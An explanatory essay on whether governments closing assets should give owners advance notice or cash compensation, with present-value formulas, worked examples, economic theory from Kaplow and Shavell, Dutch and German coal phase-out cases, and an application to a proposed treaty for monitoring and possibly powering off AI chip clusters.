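# Notice Periods and Cash Compensation for Closing Power Plants and AI Chip Clusters

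## What owners lose in a mandatory closure, and two ways to make it good

A mandatory closure is a government order that makes the owner of a working asset, such as a coal-fired power plant, stop running it earlier than the owner would have chosen. Governments that issue such orders often want to reduce the owner's loss, and sometimes the law requires them to. They can pay the owner cash compensation, or they can announce the closure well in advance so that the owner can keep earning until the closure date, when the asset must stop running. The time between the announcement and the closure date is the notice period.

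Most experience with choosing between notice and cash compensation comes from coal and nuclear power. Since 2025, some researchers have proposed that governments bring large clusters of AI chips under international control and, in some cases, switch them off, which would raise the same choice. A power plant can run for forty years, while an AI chip is profitable for only a few, so months of notice can be worth as much to a chip owner as years are to a utility. But a large cluster that keeps running for those months can train a very powerful AI model.

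### What the owner stands to lose

The owner's loss is the profit that the asset would still have made. Its remaining value is the present value of that profit, meaning the sum of each future year's operating profit, marked down because money later is worth less than money now:

V = π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + … + πₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here π is revenue minus running costs in a given year, r is the discount rate, and n is the number of years the asset would keep earning more than it costs to run. At a discount rate of 7%, a hypothetical plant that would earn €60 million a year after running costs for ten more years has a remaining value of about €421 million.

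The formula leaves out what the owner paid for the plant. That money is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot get back whether the plant closes or not. Company accounts still record it, though, and this causes much confusion. Suppose the invented plant cost €1 billion twenty years ago and the company spreads that cost evenly over a book life of forty years. The accounts then still show €500 million. An owner who asks for that amount is asking for too much, since the plant would have earned only €421 million.

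The opposite mistake is to assume that an owner has nothing to lose once a plant's book value reaches zero. *RWE's coal phaseout compensation demands defy market prices*, a critique from the energy-finance think tank IEEFA, concerns the German utility RWE and an earlier German scheme that paid owners to move lignite plants into a standby reserve. The plants in that scheme were 42 years old on average. Utilities commonly write such plants off over up to 40 years, so the accounts showed no value left to lose, yet energy consumers still paid. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but a plant with a book value of zero may still make money every day, and its owner loses that income when it closes.

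An owner's loss depends on the plant's economic life, the years for which running it earns more than it costs. Prices determine this at least as much as physical wear does. *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026), a study of 850 plants, gives the carbon price at which an owner does better to close: €44.9 per tonne of CO2 for natural gas, €46.9 for hard coal and €68.2 for lignite. Lignite is the dirtiest of the three, but lignite plants stay profitable at the highest carbon price because their fuel costs €2.3 per megawatt-hour, against €55 for gas. A rise in the carbon price can therefore end one plant's economic life while an older, dirtier plant has years left. If a government pays to close a plant whose economic life is already over, it is paying for a closure that would have happened anyway.

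### Money now, or time to earn it

For any period of notice, some sum of money would give an owner the same relief. The legal economist Kaplow (2003) makes this point in *Transition Policy* about delaying any rule change that hurts existing investments. The relief from a given notice period depends on how long the asset had left. Five years' notice would let the owner of the hypothetical plant keep a little over half of its remaining value. An owner whose plant had four years left would lose nothing, while one with thirty years of steady earnings ahead would keep about a third.

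Kaplow compares the two methods using the example of a ban on a hazardous product. If the government compensates the producers, production stops at once, whereas delaying the ban lets the hazard continue, and new producers may even enter the business before the deadline. Kaplow therefore ranks compensation above delay when both provide the same amount of relief.

Cash compensation and notice periods also burden different people. The public pays for cash compensation. The World Bank observes that the costs of moving away from coal typically fall on governments short of money, which must either borrow or pass the costs on to taxpayers and electricity customers. A notice period adds nothing to public spending, which is much of its appeal, but it leaves people exposed to harm until the closure. For a coal plant, these are people downwind and people affected by a warmer climate; for an AI cluster,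 they are anyone whom a dangerous model could hurt. They seldom take part in the negotiations. The owner bears the loss of any remaining value that the notice period doesn't cover.

Notice is easier than cash in one respect. Cash requires someone to work out each owner's loss, and the owner knows far more about it than the government does. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts (2024)*, a study of auctions for closing coal plants, notes that owners therefore have a reason to overstate what closure would cost them, and officials cannot readily check. Its remedy is to make owners compete for the payments. A delay, as Kaplow notes, needs no individual assessment, but it gives some owners too much and others too little.

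Germany has combined advance notice with cash compensation. According to Clean Energy Wire's *EU clears €1.75 billion in compensation for early coal plant closures*, LEAG will shut its lignite plants in eastern Germany in stages in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, and it can also receive up to €1.75 billion for lost profits and for helping its employees into new jobs. In the parallel case of RWE, Germany revised how it calculated the company's lost profits after the European Commission opened an investigation into the deal, according to Modern Power Systems' *EC approves compensation for early phase out of coal*.

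A government could also give owners nothing. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about government action is in many ways like any other business uncertainty, and that markets handle such risks better than government relief does. Investors can insure or diversify their holdings, and if they expect compensation, they will invest too much in things that a government may later have good reason to ban. The argument is strongest where investors could see the order coming. Kaplow concedes in a later article that it is weaker where governments ban beneficial things, because the fear of uncompensated bans then discourages beneficial investment. Politics may also favor compensation, which *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* presents as a "pay-to-break" policy that may succeed where making polluters pay does not.

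### AI chips and why some researchers want them in known places

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training creates or alters a model by using a huge amount of data to adjust its internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can often do both, and it can be hard to tell from outside the building which they are doing.

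Proposals to control AI chip clusters often use two units. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by its total FLOP. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision. FLOP relate to H100-equivalents as kilowatt-hours relate to kilowatts, so a small cluster can reach the same total as a large one if it runs for long enough.

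*Hyperscalers control most compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. If ownership of coal plants were this concentrated, a phase-out would mean negotiating mainly with five American utilities.

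The most detailed plan for these chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans, built with anything like present methods, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full text of a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop large training runs but let people keep using existing AI. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training, and the security features of today's chips aren't good enough for them to do this remotely. They would need to know where the chips are and have physical access to them.

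The proposal therefore requires consolidation, which means bringing AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds this requirement only in this one. The paper still bases its own account of adequate control on it, partly because consolidation offers a reliable last resort. If monitoring fails, an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point.

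### The draft agreement

The draft covers any set of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals would exceed the threshold, but three standard eight-chip servers in one building would. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find and register all such clusters on its territory and move them into declared facilities. A separate day-by-day timetable puts the largest sites first.

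Governments would not take ownership. A large data centre could stay where it is as long as inspectors can monitor it. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site, but they would still own the chips and use them remotely.

The limits on use are stricter. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains an existing model. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so companies had already exceeded the ceiling by the time the paper was written.

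The draft gives little detail on compensation. Scher and colleagues mention the US constitutional rule on takings and suggest that governments might buy chips outright, subsidise electricity for owners who cooperate, or buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody repairs them in secret. They give no formula for what an owner should receive.

No such agreement exists yet, and the proposal's own drafters write that the political will for one is missing. The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but nothing they have agreed to so far affects anyone's chips. In September 2026 they agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen that November, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump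 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary told reporters that the two leaders did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### Four degrees of loss

For most chips, the 120-day deadline would work more like a start date for oversight than a notice period for closure. From that day, inspectors would monitor the cluster and could stop forbidden uses. The owner could then face anything from a minor inconvenience to a total loss.

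**Monitoring in place** is the lightest measure. The data centre stays where it is and keeps selling inference, but its owner has to install tamper-proof equipment, admit inspectors and declare what the chips are doing. The agreement's technical body could also limit the speed of the chips or of the connections between them to rule out hidden training. A slower cluster earns less, but the owner still keeps most of the remaining value.

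**Relocation** would fall on the owners of small clusters, those below about 1,000 H100-equivalents. They would face the move, some weeks without service, and an empty server room. Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially onerous, because cloud customers already work on machines they never see. That seems to understate the burden on a firm that bought its own hardware to keep its data in the building.

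**Losing the right to train large models** would hit the leading AI developers hardest, and they would usually face monitoring as well. Their loss is what their chips would have earned with large-scale training minus what they can earn without it. This is much harder to estimate than a coal plant's lost profit. If every company switched its training chips to inference at once, the price of inference would probably fall, which would also hurt firms that had never trained a large model. But the draft also allows caps on the production of new chips and restricts research into better ones, so existing chips would compete with fewer and slower new ones. Kaplow points out that owners of old assets can even end up better off when a rule shuts out new competitors, and this might happen to some chip owners.

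All three degrees rest on the assumption that inference is safe enough to continue. Scher and colleagues based that assumption on the AI models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. They say that if a model could cause catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference too. The more capable existing models are when an agreement begins, the closer owners would come to the last degree.

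**Power-off or destruction** is that last degree. Under the draft, if inspectors cannot be confident that chips are not doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. A country that withdraws from the agreement would have to hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable during the twelve months between announcing its departure and leaving. An owner loses almost as much money when chips are switched off as when they are destroyed, even though the owner keeps the chips and might one day turn them on again. Scher and colleagues expect secure remote monitoring to need another two to five years of development, and they put the life of an AI chip at only a few years. An owner who waits that long gets the chips back after most of their earning years have passed.

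A chip cluster closes in the way a coal plant does only if it is powered off or destroyed. A coal plant sells no electricity after its closure date, but a monitored cluster could still sell inference on day 121 much as it did on day 119. If a government compensated every owner under the draft for the full remaining value of their chips, it would in most cases be paying for profits the owner was still going to make.

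## Calculating how much money a notice period replaces

An owner keeps earning during the notice period, so a government that wants to pay only for the loss has to subtract those earnings from the asset's remaining value. The share recovered during notice is the earnings divided by that value. The calculation requires the length of the notice, the number of years the asset had left, the rate at which its profit is falling, and the discount rate.

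### Deriving the share

An asset that earns a steady profit of π a year forever has a present value of π/r at a discount rate of r. At 8%, €60 million a year is worth €750 million, because €750 million invested at 8% would yield €60 million a year. If the profit shrinks at a rate of d a year, the value drops to π/(r + d). Discounting and shrinking profit both make later years count for less, so their rates add up to a single rate, k = r + d.

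No plant earns for ever. The first T years are worth the value of earning for ever minus today's value of everything after year T. That later income is worth π/k multiplied by e^(−kT), where e is the constant 2.718… that turns up whenever something grows or shrinks continuously. The first T years are therefore worth

π/k × (1 − e^(−kT))

If T is the notice period, N, this is what the owner earns before the closure date. If T is L, the number of years the asset would have kept earning, it is the whole remaining value. Dividing the first amount by the second cancels π/k and leaves

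share recovered = (1 − e^(−kN)) / (1 − e^(−kL))

N and L are in years, and the rate is a decimal, so 8% is 0.08. If the notice period is longer than the asset's remaining life, the owner loses nothing and the share is 100%.

When k is zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the share is N/L. This happens when profit grows exactly as fast as discounting shrinks it, so each year's profit is worth the same today. If profit grows faster than that, the last years are worth the most, and notice recovers less than N/L.

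The annual profit cancels out of the formula, so officials can calculate what share a notice period replaces without seeing the company's accounts. They need the accounts only to convert the remaining share into euros.

### A power plant with thirty years left

Suppose a plant earns a steady €60 million a year, has thirty years left, and gets ten years' notice. The discount rate is 8% and profit isn't falling, so k is 0.08. The top of the fraction is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 0.551. The bottom is 1 − e^(−2.4), or 0.909. The owner recovers 0.551/0.909, which is about 61%. (Counting each year's profit at the end of the year, as the earlier formula for remaining value did, gives 60%.)

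The plant's remaining value is €682 million. Ten years of operation are worth €413 million of that, so to compensate the owner fully, the government would have to pay the other 39%, or €269 million, on the day of the announcement. If it waited until the closure date, it would also owe ten years of interest at 8%, bringing the payment to €599 million. Paying only €269 million at closure would cover less than half of the owner's loss.

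With 120 days' notice, the deadline in the draft AI agreement, this plant's owner would recover only about 3% of its value, or €19 million. The owner of an asset with three years left, as an AI chip might have, would recover about 12% in that time, even if the asset's profit held steady.

The owner needs about seven and a half years to recover half of the plant's value through notice alone, and more than twenty-one years to recover 90%. The last years of a plant's life take just as long to wait through as earlier ones but are worth little today, so they are cheap to replace with cash.

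The table below shows how the result of ten years' notice changes with the plant's remaining life and the discount rate. The amounts in brackets are the cash still owed at the announcement, assuming the same €60 million a year.

| Years left | 4% discount rate | 8% discount rate | 12% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 73% (€182m) | 79% (€111m) | 84% (€68m) |
| 20 | 60% (€331m) | 69% (€186m) | 77% (€105m) |
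| 30 | 47% (€554m) | 61% (€269m) | 72% (€137m) |
| 40 | 41% (€703m) | 57% (€306m) | 70% (€146m) |

The payment depends more on the discount rate than on the plant's assumed remaining life. At 8%, an owner gains €37 million by persuading officials that the plant had forty years left instead of thirty, but persuading them to use 4% instead of 8% more than doubles the payment. A company therefore has good reason to argue for a 4% discount rate when the government values its old projects, even if it demands a 12% return from its new ones.

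Falling profit raises the share recovered during notice in the same way as a higher discount rate. If the plant's profit falls by 5% a year, k rises to 0.13, ten years' notice recovers 74%, and the cash owed drops from €269 million to €116 million. Much of a negotiation over an old coal plant will be about whether its profits would have lasted.

### What the formula leaves out

The figures above treat future profit as certain. Suppose instead that electricity prices fall just after the announcement and the plant's profit halves for good. The plant would then be worth €341 million if it could stay open. An owner who took the full remaining value in cash would still have €682 million, while one who took ten years' notice and €269 million would end up with about €475 million. Cash moves the risk of changing prices to the public, while notice leaves it with the owner. An owner given notice also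 can't wait out a bad decade, because the plant will have closed by the time prices recover.

The owner also has less reason to maintain the plant as the closure date approaches. Suppose the plant needs a €50 million overhaul, without which it will earn €8 million a year less. The overhaul is clearly worthwhile with thirty years left, but with fewer than about nine it no longer pays for itself, and a sensible owner will skip it and accept more breakdowns. Skilled staff may also leave early for more secure jobs, and the owner may have to pay them extra to stay. Both effects are likely to reduce profit towards the end of a notice period, so the formula somewhat overstates what the owner recovers.

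Debt changes who takes the loss, but not what the plant is worth. Banks that lent the owner €450 million against a plant worth €682 million would have felt safe, but after the announcement the plant's remaining earnings are worth €413 million, less than the loan. If the loan falls due during the notice period, no bank will want to renew it on the old terms, and the owner could go bankrupt while the plant is still profitable.

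Closing a plant early brings forward the income and costs that come at the end of its life. If the owner can sell the site and its grid connection for €50 million in year ten instead of year thirty, the earlier sale is worth an extra €18 million today. If cleaning up the site costs €100 million, paying for it twenty years sooner costs an extra €36 million today. Subtracting the gain and adding the cost raises the cash owed from €269 million to €287 million. An owner who bills the government for the entire clean-up asks for too much, because the owner would have had to pay for it eventually anyway.

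### Why relief can encourage too much investment

The formula gives the sum that would fully compensate an owner, but some economists doubt that governments should aim for full compensation. Kaplow argues that any form of relief encourages over-investment, and compares this to building on a flood plain. If the government promises to cover half of any flood damage, people build more there than they should. Private insurance doesn't correct this, because insurers will cover the other half at a premium that leaves out the government's share.

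The same thing can happen with power plants. Suppose a plant like the one above would cost €600 million to build, and investors see an even chance that the government will have good reason to close it after ten years. The plant is worth €682 million if it stays open and €413 million if it closes, or about €547 million on average. Without relief, nobody builds it, which is the right decision. If investors expect full compensation, the plant is worth €682 million to them either way, so they build it, and taxpayers cover the difference if it closes.

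Kaplow would sometimes go further and make owners pay for past harm. He argues that if the government has only just discovered that a product was harmful all along, charging producers for the earlier harm gives future producers a reason to look for dangers themselves. This argument depends on the government being right about the harm. In 2003 he wrote that readers had sometimes taken his 1986 article as a case for particular rules, when he meant to offer a way of analysing them. He partly blamed "excessive exuberance or carelessness on my part".

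Governments are not very consistent about when they give relief. Kaplow observed in 1986 that they widely give it after property takings, tax reforms and deregulation, but give none when courts gradually change liability rules, although an investor can lose just as much from either kind of change.

If a government is going to give owners relief anyway, Kaplow ranks payment first, exemptions for existing assets second and delay last. He also usually prefers applying part of a rule immediately to delaying all of it. The final tightening of a restriction tends to achieve the least, so a rule at 90% strength loses much less than a tenth of the benefit, while a delay that gives owners the same relief loses about a tenth. For a coal plant, a partial rule might cap running hours. The owner would run the plant when electricity prices were highest and could keep a good part of the profit while burning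 far less coal.

This case against relief relies on private markets to spread the risk, which is one weakness. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, accepted that private insurance made financial relief unnecessary. But Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argued that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, because a new law affects everyone it covers at the same time and an insurer would face all the claims together. He concluded that governments should generally make legal changes milder than they otherwise would. Kaplow's best answer is that large companies don't need insurance, since their shareholders have many other investments. This applies to a listed utility but not to a family whose savings are in one small plant.

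### When existing assets should keep running

In his 2008 article, Shavell instead starts by asking whether an old asset should have to meet a new rule at all. In his example, a factory installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, and a better, cheaper one has since come onto the market. A new factory should clearly install the better scrubber. The old factory would have to buy a second scrubber, and the public would gain only from the additional smoke it removed.

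In Shavell's example, a firm's existing safety device keeps the risk of a $700,000 accident at 7%, and a new one costing $20,000 would cut the risk to 5%. Replacing the old device would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm, so the firm should keep it. If an accident would instead cost $900,000, and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, replacement would prevent $27,000 of expected harm and the firm should switch. The case for switching is stronger if the old device has high maintenance costs or a good resale price, and weaker if removing it and refitting the building would be expensive.

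This is a reason to exempt some existing assets even if we ignore their owners' losses, and Shavell thinks that Kaplow and others overlooked it. He argues that they were right about rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause, because those firms will work out for themselves when to replace old equipment. But many rules instead prescribe a standard, so the regulator has to decide which old assets are worth changing.

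But exemptions can easily last too long. The US Clean Air Act exempted power plants built before 1970 from the standards for newer ones, with no end date. When Shavell wrote, many of these plants were still running, and they caused most of the air pollution from American power generation. He thinks this was a mistake, since old plants cost more to maintain each year while pollution controls improve. He would have either limited the exemption in time, which would have made it in effect a notice period, or made owners show why it should continue. He sees no such problem with exempting houses that stand too close to the road, because moving a house will always be expensive and the benefit will always be small.

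Shavell's test, applied to a closure, compares the profit from another year of running with the harm that year would do. If the plant with €60 million in annual profit does €100 million of harm a year, the harm over a ten-year notice period has a present value of €688 million. The government could instead close the plant at once and pay the owner €413 million, the present value of its profits over those ten years. The public would be €275 million better off and the owner no worse off. Setting aside the costs of raising taxes and replacing the electricity, the public does better with payment than with notice whenever a year's harm exceeds a year's profit, even though notice saves the government the payment.

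### Fairness, reliance and political consent

Owners usually argue more simply that they relied on the existing law when they invested, so the government should not change it. Kaplow finds this circular, because owners have grounds to expect relief only if governments normally give it. Someone who makes a thirty-year investment surely knows that laws will change in that time.

Shavell also rejects a common version of the argument, that fear of stricter rules will discourage useful investment. A firm that meets a pollution standard still doesn't pay for the pollution the standard allows, so there is probably too much of the polluting activity already.

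It would be a mistake to conclude that reliance never matters.

 

In *Do Promises Towards Fossil Fuel Owners Matter?*, the philosopher Lazou (2023) distinguishes claims for money already spent from claims for lost future profits, which owners tend to conflate. A government may owe people what they spent if it wrongfully led them to expect stable rules and they spent the money because of it, as when it subsidises petrol cars and bans them a few years later. Owners can claim lost future profits only if the government promised that the activity would stay legal. Lazou finds few such promises to fossil fuel owners and thinks an unjust promise creates no entitlement anyway.

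This gives a different sum from the formula, because remaining value excludes sunk costs, while Lazou's claim for wasted investment is based on them. An owner who built a plant twenty years ago and has earned the money back would get little or nothing, however profitable the plant still is, but one who opened a plant two years ago at the government's urging could have a strong claim. That seems closer to most people's sense of fairness than paying both owners for every lost year of profit.

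Trebilcock, a law professor at the University of Toronto, argues in *Dealing with Losers* that leaders can pass major reforms over the opposition of powerful interests if they soften the losses and appeal to voters' values. Kaplow objects that the most influential groups will get the payments, whether or not the reform is a good one, and that the prospect of a payout encourages groups to lobby for privileges in the first place.

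Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023), in *Buy-in for Buyouts*, ran survey experiments on voters' views of paying the coal industry to accept a phase-out and the tax-preparation industry to accept simpler tax filing. They found that such buyouts can win majority support and are much more popular when the money goes to workers instead of companies. The main objection was moral, since many respondents didn't think an industry deserved money for giving up something harmful.

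In the same surveys, most respondents did not oppose cancelling the compensation once the reform had passed, and the reform's strongest supporters were the most willing to cancel it. Owners therefore have reason to be wary of a promise of €599 million in ten years, even though on paper it equals €269 million today. A later government could also shorten a notice period, but the owner would keep the profits already earned.

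### Assets bought after the announcement

A government should not extend relief to new assets, whatever it decides about existing ones. Someone who builds a plant after the announcement knows when it must close and can decide whether it is still worth building. Paying that owner for the years after the closure date would reward an investment the government was trying to prevent.

Refusing to pay cash compensation may not be enough to prevent the rush of new entrants that Kaplow warns about. Suppose that three years into a ten-year notice period, an investor can build a plant for €300 million that earns €60 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, the remaining seven years of earnings are worth about €322 million, so the investor would build the plant without any compensation, and the notice period would have added a polluting plant. To prevent this, the government should let only existing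 assets run until the closure date.

The cut-off should come early, because investors can see a law coming long before it passes. Massachusetts zoning law, which Shavell cites, is a sensible model. A new zoning rule there doesn't apply to buildings or uses that lawfully existed or had lawfully begun, or to permits that had been issued, before the first notice of the public hearing was published. Developers therefore can't use the months of debate to rush in under the old rule.

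A closure law also needs a rule for upgrades to old assets. Under the Clean Air Act, an exempt power plant could lose its exemption through a major modification but not through routine maintenance, and companies and regulators spent years in court over the difference. The law can avoid some of these disputes by basing any payment on each plant's capacity and expected remaining life on the cut-off date. The owner may still replace a boiler, but doing so does not increase the payment.

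Anyone who buys the thirty-year plant after the announcement will pay about €413 million for its remaining earnings, so the seller has already taken the loss. The €269 million should go to the seller, unless the contract transfers the claim and the buyer has paid for it.

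## What coal and nuclear closures gave in years and in money

If notice replaces cash, owners who got more time should have received less money per megawatt closed. Some governments followed this rule openly. Elsewhere, the payment depended more on electricity prices, the age of the plants, or how much the government needed the owner's agreement.

### The Netherlands

The Netherlands comes closest to a controlled comparison, because a single law gave different plants very different amounts of time to stop burning coal. In December 2019 parliament banned burning coal for electricity and sorted the country's five coal plants by efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that a plant turns into electricity. Plants with an efficiency of 44% or more could burn coal until the end of 2029. Less efficient plants that could also burn biomass had until the end of 2024. Any other plant had to stop by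 1 January 2020. This applied only to Hemweg, a 650-megawatt plant in Amsterdam owned by the Swedish utility Vattenfall.

Parliament adopted the law on 11 December, so Hemweg's formal notice was three weeks. Vattenfall must have known about the plan earlier, since Brussels was already asking the Dutch government about it in June. The government was in a hurry because the courts had ordered it, in the Urgenda case, to cut emissions by 25% by 2020, and Hemweg produced 2% of Dutch CO2 emissions. On 20 December the government granted Vattenfall €52.5 million, or about €81,000 per megawatt.

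The other four plants got no cash for the ban. The law offered compensation only to an owner who suffered disproportionately compared with the others. The European Commission's *State Aid SA.54537 (2020/NN)* (2020) records that the Dutch government regarded the other plants' five or ten years as "compensation in kind", because their owners could keep making profits or convert to another fuel. Hemweg's owner needed money to be on an equal footing with them. The best comparison is with Amercentrale 9, which was almost the same age as Hemweg and whose owner got five years but no money.

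The payment covered the profits Hemweg would have made until it needed a major upgrade. Officials and Vattenfall estimated the plant's revenue, subtracted fuel, carbon allowances, tax and investment, and discounted the result at 9.1%. They adjusted it for the cost of dismissing staff and for a tax advantage from writing the plant off early. The published decision does not give the number of years until the upgrade. If it was five years and the adjustments are ignored, Hemweg would have earned about €13.5 million a year, which is a small profit for a plant of that size.

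Ten years' notice probably did not fully compensate the owners of the newest plants, three of which had opened only in 2015 and 2016. If one of those three would otherwise have run for forty years at a steady profit, and the discount rate is 8%, the formula for the share recovered during notice gives about 59%. The owner would lose the other 41% of the plant's remaining value. If profits were going to fall by 5% a year anyway, the loss would be about 26%. The Dutch government treated such losses as part of the normal risk of owning a coal plant, and two of the owners took the government to arbitration.

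In 2020 the government cut into the notice it had given by announcing a temporary cap, which would limit the three newest plants to 35% of their capacity from 2022 to 2024. This time it had to pay the owners, who claimed about €1.9 billion for the full three years. The cap began on 1 January 2022, but the government withdrew it on 20 June, after Russia's war in Ukraine had made gas scarce. In a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet verbod op kolen bij elektriciteitsproductie* (2023), the parliamentary file on the cap, the climate minister awarded RWE €331.8 million, including interest.

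RWE received more than six times as much for less than six months of restricted output as Vattenfall did for closing Hemweg permanently. RWE's plant is over twice as large, but most of the difference comes from electricity prices. The government had fixed the compensation rules in 2021, and they used the prices the market expected on 21 December 2021, during an energy crisis. The minister wrote that nobody had foreseen such price peaks when drafting the law, and that he could not change the method afterwards.

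The final bill was smaller than the claims, partly because the cap ended early and partly because officials could use the plants' actual output to work out what the cap had prevented. Uniper, the German owner of the second plant, received €165.3 million, and the third owner, Onyx, received nothing. A later minister explained in the Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet verbod op kolen bij elektriciteitsproductie* (2024) that Onyx had lost income because it chose to prolong unnecessary maintenance, not because of the cap. The two awards add up to €497.1 million. They had to wait for the European Commission, which ruled in April 2026 that they were not state aid, according to MLex's *Dutch money for coal plant operators isn't state aid, EU Commission says* (2026).

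The payments are better explained by the 2019 law than by short notice alone, since the owners had more than a year's warning of the cap. The law had let these plants run freely until 2030 in place of compensation, so the government had to pay when it took back some of that time.

In November 2021 the Dutch government agreed to pay up to €212.5 million for the early closure of Onyx's 731-megawatt plant in Rotterdam (S&P Global, 2021). The plant was six years old and had eight years left under the ban, so the price of up to €291,000 per megawatt gives an idea of what the owner of a young plant might ask for. Onyx was to shut the plant within two months of meeting certain conditions, which included a plan for the workers. The plant was still running in 2022, so the figure is an agreed price, not the cost of a completed closure.

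### Germany's lignite plants

Germany gave its lignite companies both time and money. In January 2019 a commission of politicians, companies, unions and environmental groups proposed ending coal power by 2038. Parliament passed the closure law in August 2020 and approved a contract with the two main lignite companies the following January. RWE was to receive €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) lists capacities totaling 8,812 megawatts for RWE and 6,662 for LEAG, so RWE gets about €295,000 per megawatt and LEAG up to €263,000.

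RWE closed its first unit in December 2020, less than five months after the law passed, and another five by the end of 2022. Thirteen of its sixteen units had opened between the early 1960s and the mid-1970s. Fourteen would have had no remaining book value by their closure dates. The other two, large units at Neurath that opened in 2012, would still have had a combined book value of about €570 million in 2030.

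Weighted by capacity, LEAG's plants had about fourteen years between the law and closure, while RWE's had about ten under the original contract. If the two fleets had been equally profitable, with forty years left to run and a discount rate of 7.5%, LEAG's loss per megawatt should have been about 30% smaller than RWE's, but its maximum payment per megawatt is only 11% smaller. The payments also cover the extra cost of replanning the mines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notice, but the reduction for four more years looks small.

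Two units of the same size at the Lippendorf power station must close on the same day, at the end of 2035. LEAG, which owns one, receives compensation that covers its lignite business as a whole, while the utility EnBW, which owns the other, gets nothing because the law does not make it close the unit earlier than it already intended. The owner of the Schkopau plant gets nothing for the same reason. A company that voluntarily announces an early exit can lose its claim to payment, which gives other companies a reason to keep quiet about their plans.

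In October 2022 the government and RWE agreed to bring forward the closure of three units, including the two newest, from the end of 2038 to March 2030. This took about 3,060 megawatts out of use almost nine years early. RWE received no addition to the €2.6 billion, but it could run two older units, with about 1,210 megawatts, for another fifteen months, until March 2024, while electricity was scarce and expensive. Measured as capacity multiplied by time, RWE gave up roughly eighteen times as much as it gained. Germany argued that the extra revenue, among other things, would offset the loss.

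The trade makes sense if RWE expected lignite to earn little in the 2030s, when carbon allowances would cost more. RWE also got its money sooner. The original contract would have paid the €2.6 billion in fifteen equal instalments until 2034, while the new one pays the same total by 2029. At the 7.5% discount rate Germany used, the faster schedule was worth about €210 million to RWE at the end of 2022.

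### The dispute over overpayment

Critics attacked the lignite payments from the start. Greenpeace, drawing on work by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, considered the government's assumed electricity and carbon prices arbitrary. It pointed out that the government had not subtracted the costs saved by closing a plant, which are nearly all of the plant's fixed costs and about a fifth of the mine's. It also argued that owners should be compensated for three years of lost profit, not four or five. With all three corrections, Greenpeace calculated that RWE should get at most €154 million and LEAG €189 million.

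The European Environmental Bureau, an association of environmental groups, argued that coal plants around the world had retired at an average age of 46, and that by this standard the law closed only three of fifteen RWE units early, and seven of eleven LEAG units. Others expected the rising price of carbon allowances to close the plants without any payment. The legal charity ClientEarth even thought the contract would delay the end of lignite, because market conditions would have closed the plants before the dates it fixed.

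The Commission shared some of these doubts when it opened its investigation with *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021). It questioned whether such old plants would have run for decades more without expensive upgrades. Germany's model also used price projections from 2018, and Germany had supplied detailed data for only two units.

Germany answered with a new calculation in December 2022. It estimated what each unit closing by March 2025 could have earned by staying open a little longer. For electricity and carbon allowances, it used futures prices, at which an owner could have locked in a profit in advance. For units that had already closed, it took these prices from the two weeks before closure. It subtracted the fixed costs of both plants and mines, and allowed for electricity being slightly cheaper if the plants had kept running. It counted no profits after 2026, and none more than three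 years after a unit's closure date.

Lost profits on eight units, which made up about a third of RWE's lignite capacity, were estimated at €2.2 billion in present value. The €2.6 billion that RWE would receive over ten years had a present value of only €1.7 billion. Germany therefore argued that it was paying less than RWE had lost, even without counting the other units or the mines. RWE had put its total loss at €8.7 billion.

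This was a good reply to Greenpeace because it largely incorporated all three of the group's corrections and still produced a sum above the payment. The discount rate was also disputed, with Germany using 7.5% and RWE using 3.5% in its own calculations, but it hardly mattered over such a short period.

But the calculation worked because electricity prices had risen sharply, from a German wholesale average of €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. A group of local energy companies objected that Germany was using a war to justify a sum it had promised under completely different conditions. ClientEarth added that if lost profits on units already closed or soon to close accounted for the whole payment, the money was not bringing any future closure forward.

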